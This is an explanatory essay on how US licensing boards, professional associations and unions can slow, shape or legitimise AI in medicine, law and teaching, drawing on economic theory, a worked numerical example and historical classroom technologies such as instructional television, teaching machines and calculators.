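# Professional bodies, unions and licensing boards as a check on AI in skilled occupations

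## Who the gatekeepers are and what powers they hold

In the United States, as in most rich countries, doctors, lawyers, schoolteachers, nurses and airline pilots need a license to work. Licensing boards decide who may enter most of these occupations, though a federal agency licenses pilots. Professional associations set standards and speak for the profession, and unions bargain with employers over pay and conditions. These bodies were formed to govern people, but they also have considerable influence over technology, because a new tool in a skilled occupation usually has to be used by someone whom one of them licenses, represents or advises.

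A gatekeeper is any licensing board, professional association or union that can block, delay or put conditions on the use of a technology in an occupation. AI systems now do parts of diagnosis, legal drafting and teaching, and the gatekeepers in those fields could become a check on how employers and developers deploy them. Gatekeepers could also use their powers for incumbent protection, which means preserving the income or jobs of people already in the occupation, and the same rule can serve both purposes.

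### Boards, associations and unions

A licensing board gets its power from a practice act, a statute that makes it an offence to do certain work without a licence and gives the board the job of granting licences and disciplining licence holders. A licence "conveys a legal authority to work in an occupation", according to the definition attached to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Private bodies issue certificates as evidence of skill, but a person without one may still do the work.

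Membership of a professional association is voluntary, and the association's power comes from its members and from the weight that legislators, courts and hospitals give to its opinion. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, cannot stop anyone from practising medicine, but it can publish a standard that boards and hospitals then adopt.

Unions draw their power from the employer's need for labour. Once a workforce has chosen a union, most employers must bargain with it. The resulting collective agreement is a contract on pay, staffing and working conditions, and it can also cover technology. Unions can back their demands with the threat of a strike, although many states forbid public-school teachers to strike.

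### The make-up of a licensing board

Medicine is a typical case. Every state has a Medical Practice Act and a board with authority to enforce it, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*. The governor usually appoints the members, who are volunteer physicians and, on nearly all boards now, some members of the public. Physicians' licence fees fund the boards, most of which employ lawyers, investigators and licensing specialists.

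Practitioners hold most of the seats on most state licensing boards. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, reviewed the statutes for all 1,790 boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85%, must by law have a majority of members who hold a current licence and work in the occupation. About 78% of the boards can make rules themselves. These figures reflect what the statutes require, not who attends meetings. Allensworth thinks practitioners are even more dominant in practice, because seats for the public often stand empty and some boards do not let public members vote. The count also excludes state bar associations, which regulate lawyers in many states but were not created by state statute.

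Associations lack legal power but have close ties to the boards. Allensworth told the Freakonomics podcast that licensing typically starts when members of an occupation, often backed by an association, propose a practice act to the legislature. Once the act passes, the profession gains control of the board. Associations also frequently choose the board's members. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would abolish most licensing, reviewed 17 professions across the 50 states and found that 23 states effectively let a trade association nominate the practitioners on at least one board.

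The professions defend their board seats by pointing to their expertise. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing (ARPL, 2025), a coalition of professional bodies, argues that an accountancy board needs people who know tax, audit and business advice, and that cutting professional seats loses some of that range. This is a fair point, and it applies to AI too, because somebody on a medical board has to be able to tell a bad AI reading of an X-ray from a good one.

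Some licensing boards can only advise. The National Governors Association's *State Governing Models for Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes three arrangements for regulating health workers. Some boards hire their own staff and make all licensing and disciplinary decisions. Others decide on licences while a state agency controls matters such as budgets, personnel or investigations. In the remaining states, an agency or its director holds full authority and the board is limited to advising. CLEAR's *Professional and Occupational Regulation* (2020), a survey by an association of licensing regulators, distinguished five models and received answers from 45 states and the District of Columbia. The most common model, with 25 mentions, was a board that makes its own decisions while a central agency runs the budget, staff and investigations. Fully autonomous boards had 20 mentions and purely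 advisory boards had 9.

Utah's licensing boards are an example of the weaker kind. The Utah Code makes the Division of Professional Licensing, part of the state's Department of Commerce, responsible for enforcing the licensing laws, under a director who serves at the governor's pleasure. The boards approve the pass mark for examinations, but under another section of the code, *Boards -- Duties, functions, and responsibilities*, they otherwise mostly make recommendations, including on new rules, budgets and who should get a licence. In April 2026 most of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend its trial of AI prescription renewals in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government waives certain rules for a limited, monitored trial. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*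 (2026) that the board "serves in an advisory capacity", and kept the trial going.

### The instruments

Some of the instruments below need a statute behind them. Others need only a contract, a reputation or a stubborn employee.

- Scope of practice is the set of tasks that the law reserves to holders of a given licence. Cosmetology boards sought to bring African-style hair braiding within theirs, as Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* recounts, and the number of licensed braiders fell short as a result.
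- Unauthorised practice is the offence of performing reserved tasks without a licence. North Carolina's dental board sent more than 45 cease-and-desist letters to people who sold teeth whitening.
- Title protection restricts a name and leaves the task open. Anyone may keep a client's books under such a rule, but only a person who has met the state's requirements may use the title "accountant".
- Discipline works on licence holders. A board can suspend a doctor who signs a negligent diagnosis, even if the error began in a piece of software.
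- Technical standards and accreditation govern training and methods. A board can strike a school off its approved list, and the school's graduates then do not qualify for a licence.
- Billing codes determine which medical services a doctor can readily charge for. The AMA owns the code set.
- Collective agreements bind an employer. At the video-game company ZeniMax, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools.
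- Lobbying is what remains to a body without a vote. In June 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members include 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to Utah's medical board and urged it to advocate for strong safeguards in the prescription trial. An association was asking an advisory board to give advice.
- Quiet non-use requires no authority at all. A radiologist who distrusts a program leaves its output unread.

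Medical billing codes may be the strongest instrument that any professional association holds. Current Procedural Terminology, or CPT, is a list of five-digit codes, one for each medical service. *AMA sued over CPT billing code copyright*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that federal law requires the codes in nearly every electronic health record transaction, and that Medicare, Medicaid and at least 45 states use them when setting physicians' pay. A service without a code is legal but hard to get paid for, because the insurer has no standard way to identify what the doctor did.

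An AI product usually enters this system through a temporary code, which the American Medical Association (AMA) calls Category III. While the code is in force, claims data accumulate on how often doctors use the service and what happens to their patients, and the AMA's editorial panel can later weigh that evidence when considering a permanent Category I code. The panel also classifies each AI service as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* explains that a code guarantees neither coverage nor payment, because insurers decide both. There was one AI code in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The AMA added ten more in September 2026, for a total of 43, according to its *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set*.

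The AMA could lose control of the codes. In a 2025 letter, the chairman of the Senate's health committee called the arrangement a "government-backed monopoly" and demanded answers about its fees (Cassidy, 2025). In July 2026 the federal government asked for ideas on what might replace the codes, according to *Trump officials seek public input to overhaul Medicare payment system* (Diamond and Rowland, 2026). The next month a patient group sued to put the codes in the public domain; Healthcare Dive describes the aim as free public access online. None of these challenges is mainly about AI, but any of them could end the AMA's control of the AI codes along with all the others.

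### From the maker to the patient

Suppose that a company has built software that reads chest X-rays and reports whether a shadow looks like lung cancer.

The company goes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells anything. The FDA is a federal agency that judges whether medical devices are safe and effective, and no profession runs it. Congress has removed decision-support software from FDA oversight if it meets four criteria. The first that the National Law Review lists is that the software must not analyse a medical image, so the X-ray reader is still a device. A tool that only displayed and sorted written records might well fall outside FDA oversight, especially since January 2026. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency narrowed its oversight of decision-support and wellness products that month.

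Once the FDA gives permission, the company can sell the software. It then applies for a code from the AMA's panel, the first professional gatekeeper. If the panel refuses, a hospital may still buy the software but must pay for it from its general budget.

The next possible check is at the hospital. If a union represents the radiographers or nurses, its collective agreement may require management to give notice and bargain before turning on the software. Most hospital workers in the United States have no such agreement, so most hospitals there lack this check.

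State law governs who may diagnose a patient with cancer. Diagnosis falls within the physician's scope of practice, so the hospital has a radiologist approve each report before it takes effect. A rule that requires this approval is called a sign-off requirement. The medical board doesn't examine the software, but it can revoke a radiologist's licence for approving a report carelessly. Radiologists look to their specialty's association for guidance on using the software carefully.

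The radiologist is also the final gatekeeper. She can read the software's report closely, glance at it or ignore it, and nobody outside the room may ever know which she did. The AMA lists physician adoption among the four things a clinical AI service needs in order to spread.

Of these gatekeepers, only the FDA decides whether the software itself is safe enough to sell. The professional gatekeepers mostly regulate the people and money involved.

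If the same patient goes home and asks a general chatbot what the wording of her X-ray report means, she can get an answer without any of these professional checks. No billing code is needed because nobody files a claim. No hospital with a collective agreement is involved, and no radiologist has to approve the answer or risk losing a licence over it. A board could accuse the chatbot's maker of unauthorised practice after she has received the answer.

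A chatbot that gives medical advice has probably not been cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. An older legal analysis in the National Law Review concluded that the FDA cannot treat a general chatbot as a device unless its maker promotes medical use, even if the maker knows that people ask it for medical advice. The limits of that reading are in dispute. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, as not for diagnosis, but a commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center argues that a manufacturer's disclaimer is not enough to escape regulation. The FDA acknowledges that most digital mental health products on the market are wellness apps that it has neither reviewed nor authorised.

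A June 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In an earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that a fifth of those who use AI for health give the cost or difficulty of seeing a professional as a major reason. Gatekeepers who keep AI out of the clinic therefore do not keep it away from patients, some of whom could not get into the clinic anyway.

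### How many workers stand behind a gate

About one in five employed Americans holds a licence, and unions represent about one in nine wage and salary workers. The table combines 2025 licensing figures with union figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026).

| Occupational group | Hold a licence | Have union representation |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 21.6% | 11.2% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% | 13.5% |
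| Legal | 59.8% | 8.5% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% | 35.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 17.3% | 5.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Union representation is 1.1% in the finance industry, a figure that counts workers by employer rather than by occupation. The two columns cover slightly different groups because the union figures exclude the self-employed, including doctors and lawyers who own their practices. Older studies often report a higher share of licensed workers. Allensworth cites an estimate of 29% for 2008, but it comes from a different survey, so the difference is not evidence that licensing has declined. Union membership, however, has fallen from 20.1% of wage and salary workers in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025.

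Professional gatekeepers can therefore check AI only in some fields. They are common in medicine and law, where licensing boards matter far more than unions. Teaching is the only field in the table where both are common. Programming and finance have almost no gatekeepers, so any oversight of AI there has to come from employers, customers or general law. Even in fields with many gatekeepers, the figures give an upper bound on their influence over AI, because a union contract need not mention AI. The NewsGuild, a union of journalists, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts have explicit AI provisions.

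### Slowing, shaping and legitimising

A gatekeeper slows a technology when people in the occupation adopt it later, or less widely, than they would have without the gatekeeper. This effect is hard to measure because it requires guessing what would otherwise have happened, and many technologies spread slowly because they are expensive or do not work.

Shaping means allowing the technology but changing the terms of its use, such as by adding a sign-off requirement, a duty to train staff first, or a ban on using it to cut jobs. Shaping leaves better evidence than slowing does, because somebody has usually written the terms down.

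A gatekeeper legitimises a technology when others trust it, buy it or pay for it because the gatekeeper has accepted it. This effect gets less attention in arguments about professional resistance, but it may be worth more to a developer than what the developer loses through delay. It can also mislead people if the gatekeeper endorses a product that does not deserve it.

A single billing code can have all three effects. Waiting two years for a code slows a company down, the label "assistive" shapes what doctors may bill the product as, and once the code is granted, every insurer in the country learns that the service exists. The AMA advertises this last effect, saying that codes give AI services "a recognized clinical identity", but it adds in a disclaimer that a code implies no endorsement.

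## Theory: when a gate protects the public and when it protects its keepers

Economists explain occupational licensing either as protection for buyers who cannot tell a good practitioner from a bad one, or as protection for practitioners against competition. Both explanations predict that a profession will object to some new technologies, so it is hard to tell from an objection alone whether it protects buyers or practitioners.

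### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The case for protecting buyers is clearest in medicine. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, observed that patients cannot test a treatment before they take it and usually know far less than the doctor about what it will do. Most cannot learn from experience either, because they do not fall seriously ill often enough. They are buying information, and they cannot judge its value without already having it.

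Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose the quality x of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x thousand dollars to its owner and 1.5x thousand dollars to a buyer. Every car should then be sold, but only the owner knows x. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars worth $1,000 or less to them, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner. A buyer values it at $750 and will not pay $1,000. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, a buyer values the average car on offer at no more than three-quarters of p, so nobody buys anything.

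Akerlof listed licensing among the institutions that counteract this problem, along with guarantees, brand names and chains. He did not model licensing, but adding a minimum standard to his numerical example shows how it could help. Suppose the law forbids selling any car with a quality below 2/3. At a price of $2,000, all the remaining owners are willing to sell, their average car has a quality of 4/3, and a buyer values it at exactly $2,000. The market revives, but a third of the cars stay off it, including some that a buyer would have taken at a low price if he had known their quality. Carl Shapiro likewise found, in a model of sellers' reputations, that even the best quality standard generally keeps out some items that consumers would like to buy.

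If the sellers choose the standard and raise it to 1, another sixth of the cars disappear, but the average quality of the rest rises to 1.5 and the price can go as high as $2,250. Every remaining seller prefers the stricter rule, although it prevents trades that were worth making. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) similarly concludes from a general model that minimum standards raise welfare in some cases, but that a profession that sets its own is likely to set them too high.

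Evidence that buyers cannot judge quality does not by itself justify licensing. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that such markets tend to deteriorate, but changed an assumption about suppliers' costs and found that licensing is not always desirable. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than licensing, presumably because it informs buyers without banning the cheaper option.

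Arrow also acknowledged that licensing raises the price of care and makes doctors spend expensive time on tasks that need only a fraction of their training, such as immunisation. He still thought that patients' uncertainty explained licensing better than "any idea of a monopoly seeking to increase incomes". He conceded that doctors gain from restricted entry, but argued that they could not have obtained it without public pressure, which must have had deeper causes. This is a good argument about why the public accepted licensing, but it explains less about who then decided how strict the requirements should be.

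AI changes one of Arrow's premises. Patients are no better at judging a diagnostic program than at judging a doctor, but one version of a program handles thousands of cases, so someone with enough records can measure its error rate. This strengthens the case for testing software before patients rely on it, but doesn't settle whether members of the occupation should do the testing.

### Practitioners who want less competition

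Milton Friedman put the opposing case in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which Blair and Durrance (2023) cite at the start of their article on antitrust law and the professions. Practitioners care intensely about the rules of their own trade, while each consumer buys hundreds of things and cares little about the rules for each. Legislators therefore hear mostly from practitioners, and Friedman expected licensing to become a tool for monopoly. George Stigler generalised the argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture.

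Capture could matter more for new technology than for prices. A 1979 magazine article in the Cato Institute's archive argued that licensing harms consumers even more by preventing innovation and experimentation than by raising prices. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the inventions that a rule prevented.

The two accounts are compatible. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) models a politician who weighs support from consumers against support from producers. If consumers can see quality, a licence raises prices and makes all of them worse off, while the abler producers gain. If consumers cannot see quality, some licences also benefit the consumers who care most about it but hurt those who would rather pay less. The same law can therefore protect part of the public and most of the profession, and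 the history of licensing laws provides evidence of both motives.

Self-interest can also lead a profession to police itself. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, showed that suppliers may gain from setting and enforcing quality standards. The incentive weakens as monitoring becomes more expensive and as membership grows, so an occupation with a million members has less reason to police itself than a small one.

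In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for jurisdiction, meaning control over a set of tasks. New technology unsettles the existing division of work by creating some tasks and abolishing others, and professions then press their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Flood (2016), writing about law and medicine, likewise describes practitioners competing to dominate fields of practice. Many of the contests Abbott described end in a settlement in which two professions divide the work or one accepts the other's supervision, as nurses did with doctors.

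A sign-off requirement resembles such a settlement because it allows the software but puts it under the profession's supervision. On Abbott's account, a profession would often rather supervise a machine than ban it, and might fight for that role even when little money was at stake. Allensworth's impressions of licensing boards fit this. She told Yascha Mounk, in *Rebecca Haw Allensworth on How Professional Licenses are Rigging the Game*, that she heard board members talk about identity and prestige more often than about income.

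### Pasquale's case for professional control

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an extract from his 2020 book, the law professor Frank Pasquale wants to preserve professional control. He proposes four rules for people who build AI systems. The first is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. The others forbid machines that counterfeit humanity or intensify arms races, and require every system to identify its creator, controller and owner.

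Part of Pasquale's argument in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* is about knowledge. He points out that there may be no agreed measure of a cure in psychotherapy, and that doctors reasonably differ over whether a patient should learn to live with a slight ache. An engineer who chooses what the software optimises therefore settles a question that practitioners still debate.

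Pasquale also worries that robot doctors would give a few firms an outsized say over medicine, because few have the data and money to build them. Tools that assist doctors leave room for smaller developers and for the doctors themselves. He told Lawrence Joseph in an interview for the magazine *Commonweal* that professions at their best "distribute power over a sector to labor". In a piece for the British innovation foundation Nesta, he described how this could work in practice, with doctors able to inspect the data that go into a tool and restrict the settings in which it is used.

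In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a largely admiring review, Squitieri objects that Pasquale says little about who would enforce the rules. Pasquale expects professional associations to adopt many of them voluntarily. But an association that adopted them would make its members more expensive relative to machines, and competitors would not have to follow. Squitieri concludes that the rules would need the force of law.

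Others doubt that the professions have earned the role. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, describe a "grand bargain" in which society grants professions exclusive rights over certain work and trusts them to look after the knowledge it requires. They think the bargain is failing, chiefly because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional or, in many cases, any professional. Pasquale also worries about access, but he fears that the rich will see humans while everyone else gets software. Much of the disagreement depends on what care a poor patient would get without the AI. Pasquale's rule protects her if she would see a doctor, but it may leave her with no care if she would see nobody.

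Even when the law backs it, professional control has a built-in conflict of interest, because the people who know enough to judge a tool are often the ones who lose income if it works. Pasquale gives an example from medicine. When litigants began to use clinical practice guidelines as evidence in malpractice cases, doctors who usually worked for the defence wrote guidelines that accepted a wide range of practice, and those who usually worked for plaintiffs wrote strict ones. Having the developer's engineers judge the tool instead of professionals would only substitute an interest in selling it. Any formal role for professions in overseeing AI therefore has to manage the conflict, since it cannot avoid it.

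### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI tool replaces a service for which professionals charge $60. Over 1,000 uses, it saves patients $60,000 but causes two errors that a professional would not have made, each costing the patient $10,000. Patients gain $40,000 overall, and the profession loses $60,000 in fees.

Let w be the weight that a gatekeeper gives to a dollar of its members' fees relative to a dollar of patients' gains. A gatekeeper that cares only about patients has w = 0 and approves the tool, while one that counts the two equally has w = 1. The gatekeeper objects when 60,000w > 40,000, or w > 2/3. If the tool causes e extra errors per 1,000 uses, the gatekeeper objects when w > 1 − e/6.

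| Extra errors per 1,000 uses | Patients' net gain | Gatekeeper objects when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | w is above 1 |
| 2 | $40,000 | w is above 2/3 |
| 4 | $20,000 | w is above 1/3 |
| 7 | −$10,000 | always |

With seven extra errors, patients lose $10,000, and the gatekeeper objects however it weighs its own interests against theirs. An outsider who sees only the objection cannot tell whether a self-interested body is blocking a good tool or a public-spirited one is blocking a bad tool. A selfish motive also doesn't make the objection wrong, since at seven errors objecting is right for patients even if the gatekeeper is thinking only of itself.

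Approval is more informative. A gatekeeper with w = 1/2 approves a tool only if it causes fewer than three extra errors, while one that cares only about patients approves any tool that causes fewer than six. An endorsement from people who stand to lose money is therefore better evidence of safety than one from a neutral body with the same information. This is one reason a profession's acceptance can be so valuable to a developer.

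The example also shows why legislators hear more from practitioners than from patients. The gain is $40 for each of 1,000 patients, but the loss is $6,000 for each practitioner if ten share it. People concentrate on the political battles in which their personal stake is high, as Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* puts it, so hardly any patients attend a hearing over a $40 gain.

The $60,000 in lost fees overstates what a busy profession gives up, however, because a doctor with a waiting list can fill the free hour with another paying patient. If members recover half of the lost fees this way, they lose $30,000, and the gatekeeper objects only when w exceeds 4/3. If they recover more than a third, patients and professionals together are better off with the tool. Professionals should therefore have less financial reason to resist the tool where practitioners are in short supply than where work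 is already scarce.

### When delay is worth its cost

Gatekeepers ask for a delay more often than for a permanent ban. Delay has value when the harm from a wrong decision is hard to reverse and somebody learns something useful during the wait.

Suppose the invented tool is equally likely to cause two extra errors or seven, and nobody knows which. The expected gain to patients is then $15,000 per 1,000 uses. The table compares four policies over a period long enough for ten batches of 1,000 uses. It assumes that a test, or the first batch of real use, reveals the true error rate.

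| Policy | Expected gain to patients |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | $150,000 |
| Wait for one batch, learn nothing, then adopt with no way back | $135,000 |
| Wait for one batch while testing the tool on old records, then adopt only if it is the safer kind | $180,000 |
| Adopt now, count the errors in the first batch, and withdraw the tool if it is the worse kind | $195,000 |

If adoption is irreversible, waiting for the test is worth $30,000 more than adopting at once. If the hospital can easily withdraw the tool, the same wait costs patients $15,000, because early use would have provided the same information while helping people. Waiting without a test is a pure loss in either case.

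Adoption becomes hard to reverse when a hospital dismisses the staff who could do the work without the tool, or when trainees stop learning how. A pilot scheme that keeps those staff and continues that training lets the hospital stop using the tool if it needs to. Injuries to patients can also be permanent, but they are already included in the table under the cost of errors.

A trial may also be too small to distinguish the safer version of the tool from the worse one. In 100 uses, the safer version would cause 0.2 extra errors on average and the worse version 0.7, so a trial of that size would often show no extra errors with either. Arrow remarked that patients have too few trials to learn from, and the same applies to regulators who study rare, serious errors. If the developer updates the software during the wait, the result may not apply to the new version.

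### Five tests

A gatekeeper should respond to changes in the number of errors if it cares about patients, and to changes in the fees its members earn if it cares about them. The five tests below use situations in which errors and fees do not change together, though none of the tests is conclusive.

1. The objection tracks risk rather than lost revenue. A useful comparison is a clinic that has no doctor, where the tool may be just as risky but takes no fees from anyone. A body that objects only where its members would lose work is probably protecting them. The test can mislead because risk and revenue often rise together, as in surgery, where the most dangerous work tends to pay well. It can also clear a body too easily. An objection that has nothing to do with money may still be about prestige, as Allensworth's account suggests.

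2. The gatekeeper names evidence that would satisfy it. Someone worried about seven errors should be reassured by a sound study that finds two. But a body can name a standard that no affordable study could meet, or raise the standard each time a developer meets it. An honest body may be unable to name any evidence when practitioners disagree about what a good result is, which is Pasquale's point about psychotherapy.

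3. The gatekeeper holds members to the same standard. If it rejects a tool for two extra errors, it should also act against a practitioner who makes two more than her colleagues. Allensworth told Mounk that boards were strict with outsiders and gave incompetent members repeated chances, which surprised her, because expelling members would also have reduced competition. A double standard of this kind does not make the tool safe, and the remedy may be to get stricter with members. There can also be good reason to ask more of software, since one faulty program can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

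4. The gatekeeper offers conditions short of a ban. Limits on where the tool may operate, or a requirement to report errors, can reduce harm while leaving patients most of the savings. A gatekeeper with w above 1 would object even to a tool with no extra errors, so no safety condition would satisfy it. Some conditions amount to a ban, though. If a professional must review every output for the full $60, patients save nothing and the profession keeps all its fees. A flat refusal, on the other hand, can be sincere when no condition would make the tool safe.

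5. The objection applies equally to tools that members own. Suppose that a clinic buys the invented tool, charges patients the same fees as before and saves $40,000 of its members' time. The tool still causes two errors, so patients now lose $20,000. A gatekeeper with w = 0.7 would approve this arrangement and block the outside company that offered patients a gain of $40,000. Unequal treatment can have an innocent explanation, because a board can discipline a licensed owner and may have no power over a software firm. Equal treatment can be deceptive as well: a rule that every tool must operate inside a licensed practice applies to everyone, but only members own licensed practices.

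## Historical cases from the classroom

For most of the twentieth century, American teachers had little say over which machines their schools bought, but they controlled what happened in their own classrooms, and many of the machines went unused. The cases below begin with this informal gatekeeping and end with two national programmes that teachers' organisations fought in public.

### Film, radio and television

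In 1922 Thomas Edison predicted that motion pictures would largely replace textbooks within a few years, as the education historian Larry Cuban recounts in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). Promoters of radio and television made similar promises. A six-year study of school radio concluded in 1943 that radio had spread quickly through homes but was still "a stepchild in education". This had changed little by fiscal year 1972, when public radio stations gave 2.7% of their broadcast hours to programmes for schools or for training teachers, according to the *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television and Computers*.

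Television was better funded. The Ford Foundation paid for its early use in schools, largely because rising enrolments had caused a shortage of teachers. Cuban writes that people outside the classroom planned the entire effort and that television was "hurled at teachers", who were left to act as technicians.

American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, took the idea furthest. Hack Education (2015), drawing on a 1981 book by the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm and his colleagues, describes how the governor made television the main form of instruction there in October 1964. The schools were in a bad state, and no local teacher held a mainland teaching certificate. Studio teachers, most of them from the mainland, made more than 6,000 lessons a year. Classroom teachers received instructions on what to do before, during and after each broadcast. The schedule moved on even if a class needed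 another day on a topic.

Nobody systematically asked the teachers or pupils what they thought until 1972, when a survey found that 70.6% of fifth-graders but only 23.5% of twelfth-graders said they learned better with television. In 1973 officials let teachers decide whether to use the televised lessons. High schools had stopped using them by 1975, and by 1979 the studio was making only one series. Schramm's group concluded only that television "did not accomplish the expected miracle". It could not tell whether the pupils had learned more, because nobody had measured their attainment beforehand.

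Teachers adopted some machines, including the overhead projector, the mimeograph (an early copying machine) and later the videocassette player. Cuban (1996) suggests in a newspaper essay, *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers*, that they asked whether they could learn a machine quickly, whether it broke down, and whether the class would stay in order while it ran. Reformers instead attributed limited use to a lack of equipment and training. Both explanations could be true, but computer use remained low even as access improved. American schools went from 125 students per computer in 1984 to nine in 1995, and the students who used the computers still spent only about 5% of their instructional time on them.

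Cuban describes a division of power in which administrators decide what to buy and teachers decide whether to use it. Thousands of teachers make that decision privately, so those who are keen on a machine can carry on using it. But teachers who don't use it need not give a reason, and the buyers may never learn what was wrong with the product. An organised veto, by contrast, is a public decision that binds even the teachers who want the machine, and officials who want to change it know whom to bargain with.

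Reluctance to use a technology in the classroom can coexist with official approval of it. *A Comparative Study of Selected Elementary School Teachers' and Administrators' Attitudes* surveyed elementary-school staff who had tried instructional television. Nearly 90% favoured expanding it in the nation's schools, most of them with reservations, but only 66.8% wanted to keep using it in their own classrooms. Their main complaints were the extra work and having to follow courses that outsiders had chosen. Education Week (1989) carried a statement by the president of the National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, that an ideal classroom would include a variety of technology.

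Pupils probably lost little when a competent teacher left the television off. Cuban reports that early studies found no substantial difference in test scores between televised and ordinary lessons. A research review, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media* (1973), reached a similar conclusion for radio, television, programmed lessons and computers. However, a broadcast that teaches as well as an average teacher is valuable to a school that cannot find a teacher, and the Ford Foundation had first become interested in television because of the teacher shortage.

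### Teaching machines and the associations' standards

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner built his teaching machine in the 1950s after watching his daughter's mathematics class. Molenda (2008), in *Programmed Instruction*, describes how the machine showed the pupil a small piece of information and a question. The pupil wrote an answer in a window and pulled a lever, which slid a transparent cover over the answer and revealed the correct one. Then the next small step appeared. Publishers soon found that they could print the same sequence in a book instead.

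Skinner blamed teachers' unions for resisting his teaching machines. Audrey Watters, who published a history of the machines in 2021, disagrees. She told NEA News, in *The Far-Reaching Legacy of the First 'Teaching Machines'* (2021), that the union had supported all sorts of classroom innovations and that the real obstacle was that companies could not see a profit. The NEA had an interest in publishing that view. But Michael Horn, who attacks most of Watters's commentary in his review, *The Quest for an "Automatic Teacher"*, also reads her evidence as pointing to poor business models and production mistakes.

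Some teachers liked the thought of pupils working at their own pace, but Watters says that many lost interest when they heard that the machine would let them teach 60 pupils at once instead of 20 or 25.

The professional associations responded by asking for evidence. The NEA's audiovisual department joined the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association in a Joint Committee on Programmed Instruction and Teaching Machines, which issued its *1962 Interim Report* (1963). The committee then wrote recommendations for reporting the effectiveness of programmed materials. It published a revised version in spring 1966 and *Supplement I to recommendations for reporting the effectiveness of programed instruction materials* (1966) later that year.

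This is close to what a constructive gatekeeper should do, but the committee could not make publishers comply, and it was late. Molenda dates the decline in new titles from 1966. The US Air Force had more leverage because it was a customer. It required that at least 90% of the intended trainees achieve 90% of a programme's objectives, and developers who wanted its business had to test and revise their materials until they met that standard. School districts were also customers and could in principle have required something similar.

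Programmed instruction often did well in trials. Molenda cites reviews in which it beat conventional teaching, although he suspects that part of the advantage came from novelty and the extra effort put into preparing the lessons. In large school projects in Denver and on Long Island, the programmes taught their content well enough but made little difference to the school as a whole unless it reorganised its timetable and classes around them.

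### Pocket calculators

Calculators became cheap in the mid-1970s, and the mathematics teachers' own association, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, wanted them in class. Its 1979 statement, *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom*, encouraged their use but added that pupils would still have to learn to compute. Its *Agenda for Action* (1980) called on schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers at all grade levels.

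The council had no power to put this into effect, and it did not have the support of all its members. Suydam (1981), in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*, reported that resistance in schools was still apparent even though price was no longer much of an excuse. Education Week (1986) reported that when the council adopted a stronger policy at its April 1986 meeting, teachers protested with signs that included "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Their leader, John Saxon, published mathematics textbooks, so he had a commercial interest in how schools taught arithmetic.

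State officials hesitated as well. The council asked the states' chief school officers to endorse its 1986 position that all students should be able to use calculators in lessons and examinations. Mathis (1988) reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that the request set off the longest debate of their annual meeting and that several chiefs had deep reservations. In *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, Suydam told the Los Angeles Times that resistance from parents and teachers explained why classrooms still had so few calculators more than a decade after the price fell. She noticed that parents who demanded computers for their school often opposed calculators.

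The protesters feared that children would not learn arithmetic, and researchers tested this. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold those skills back. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) covered 54 studies and found gains in computation and problem-solving when students had calculators in both lessons and tests, and no loss of skill when they had them only in lessons.

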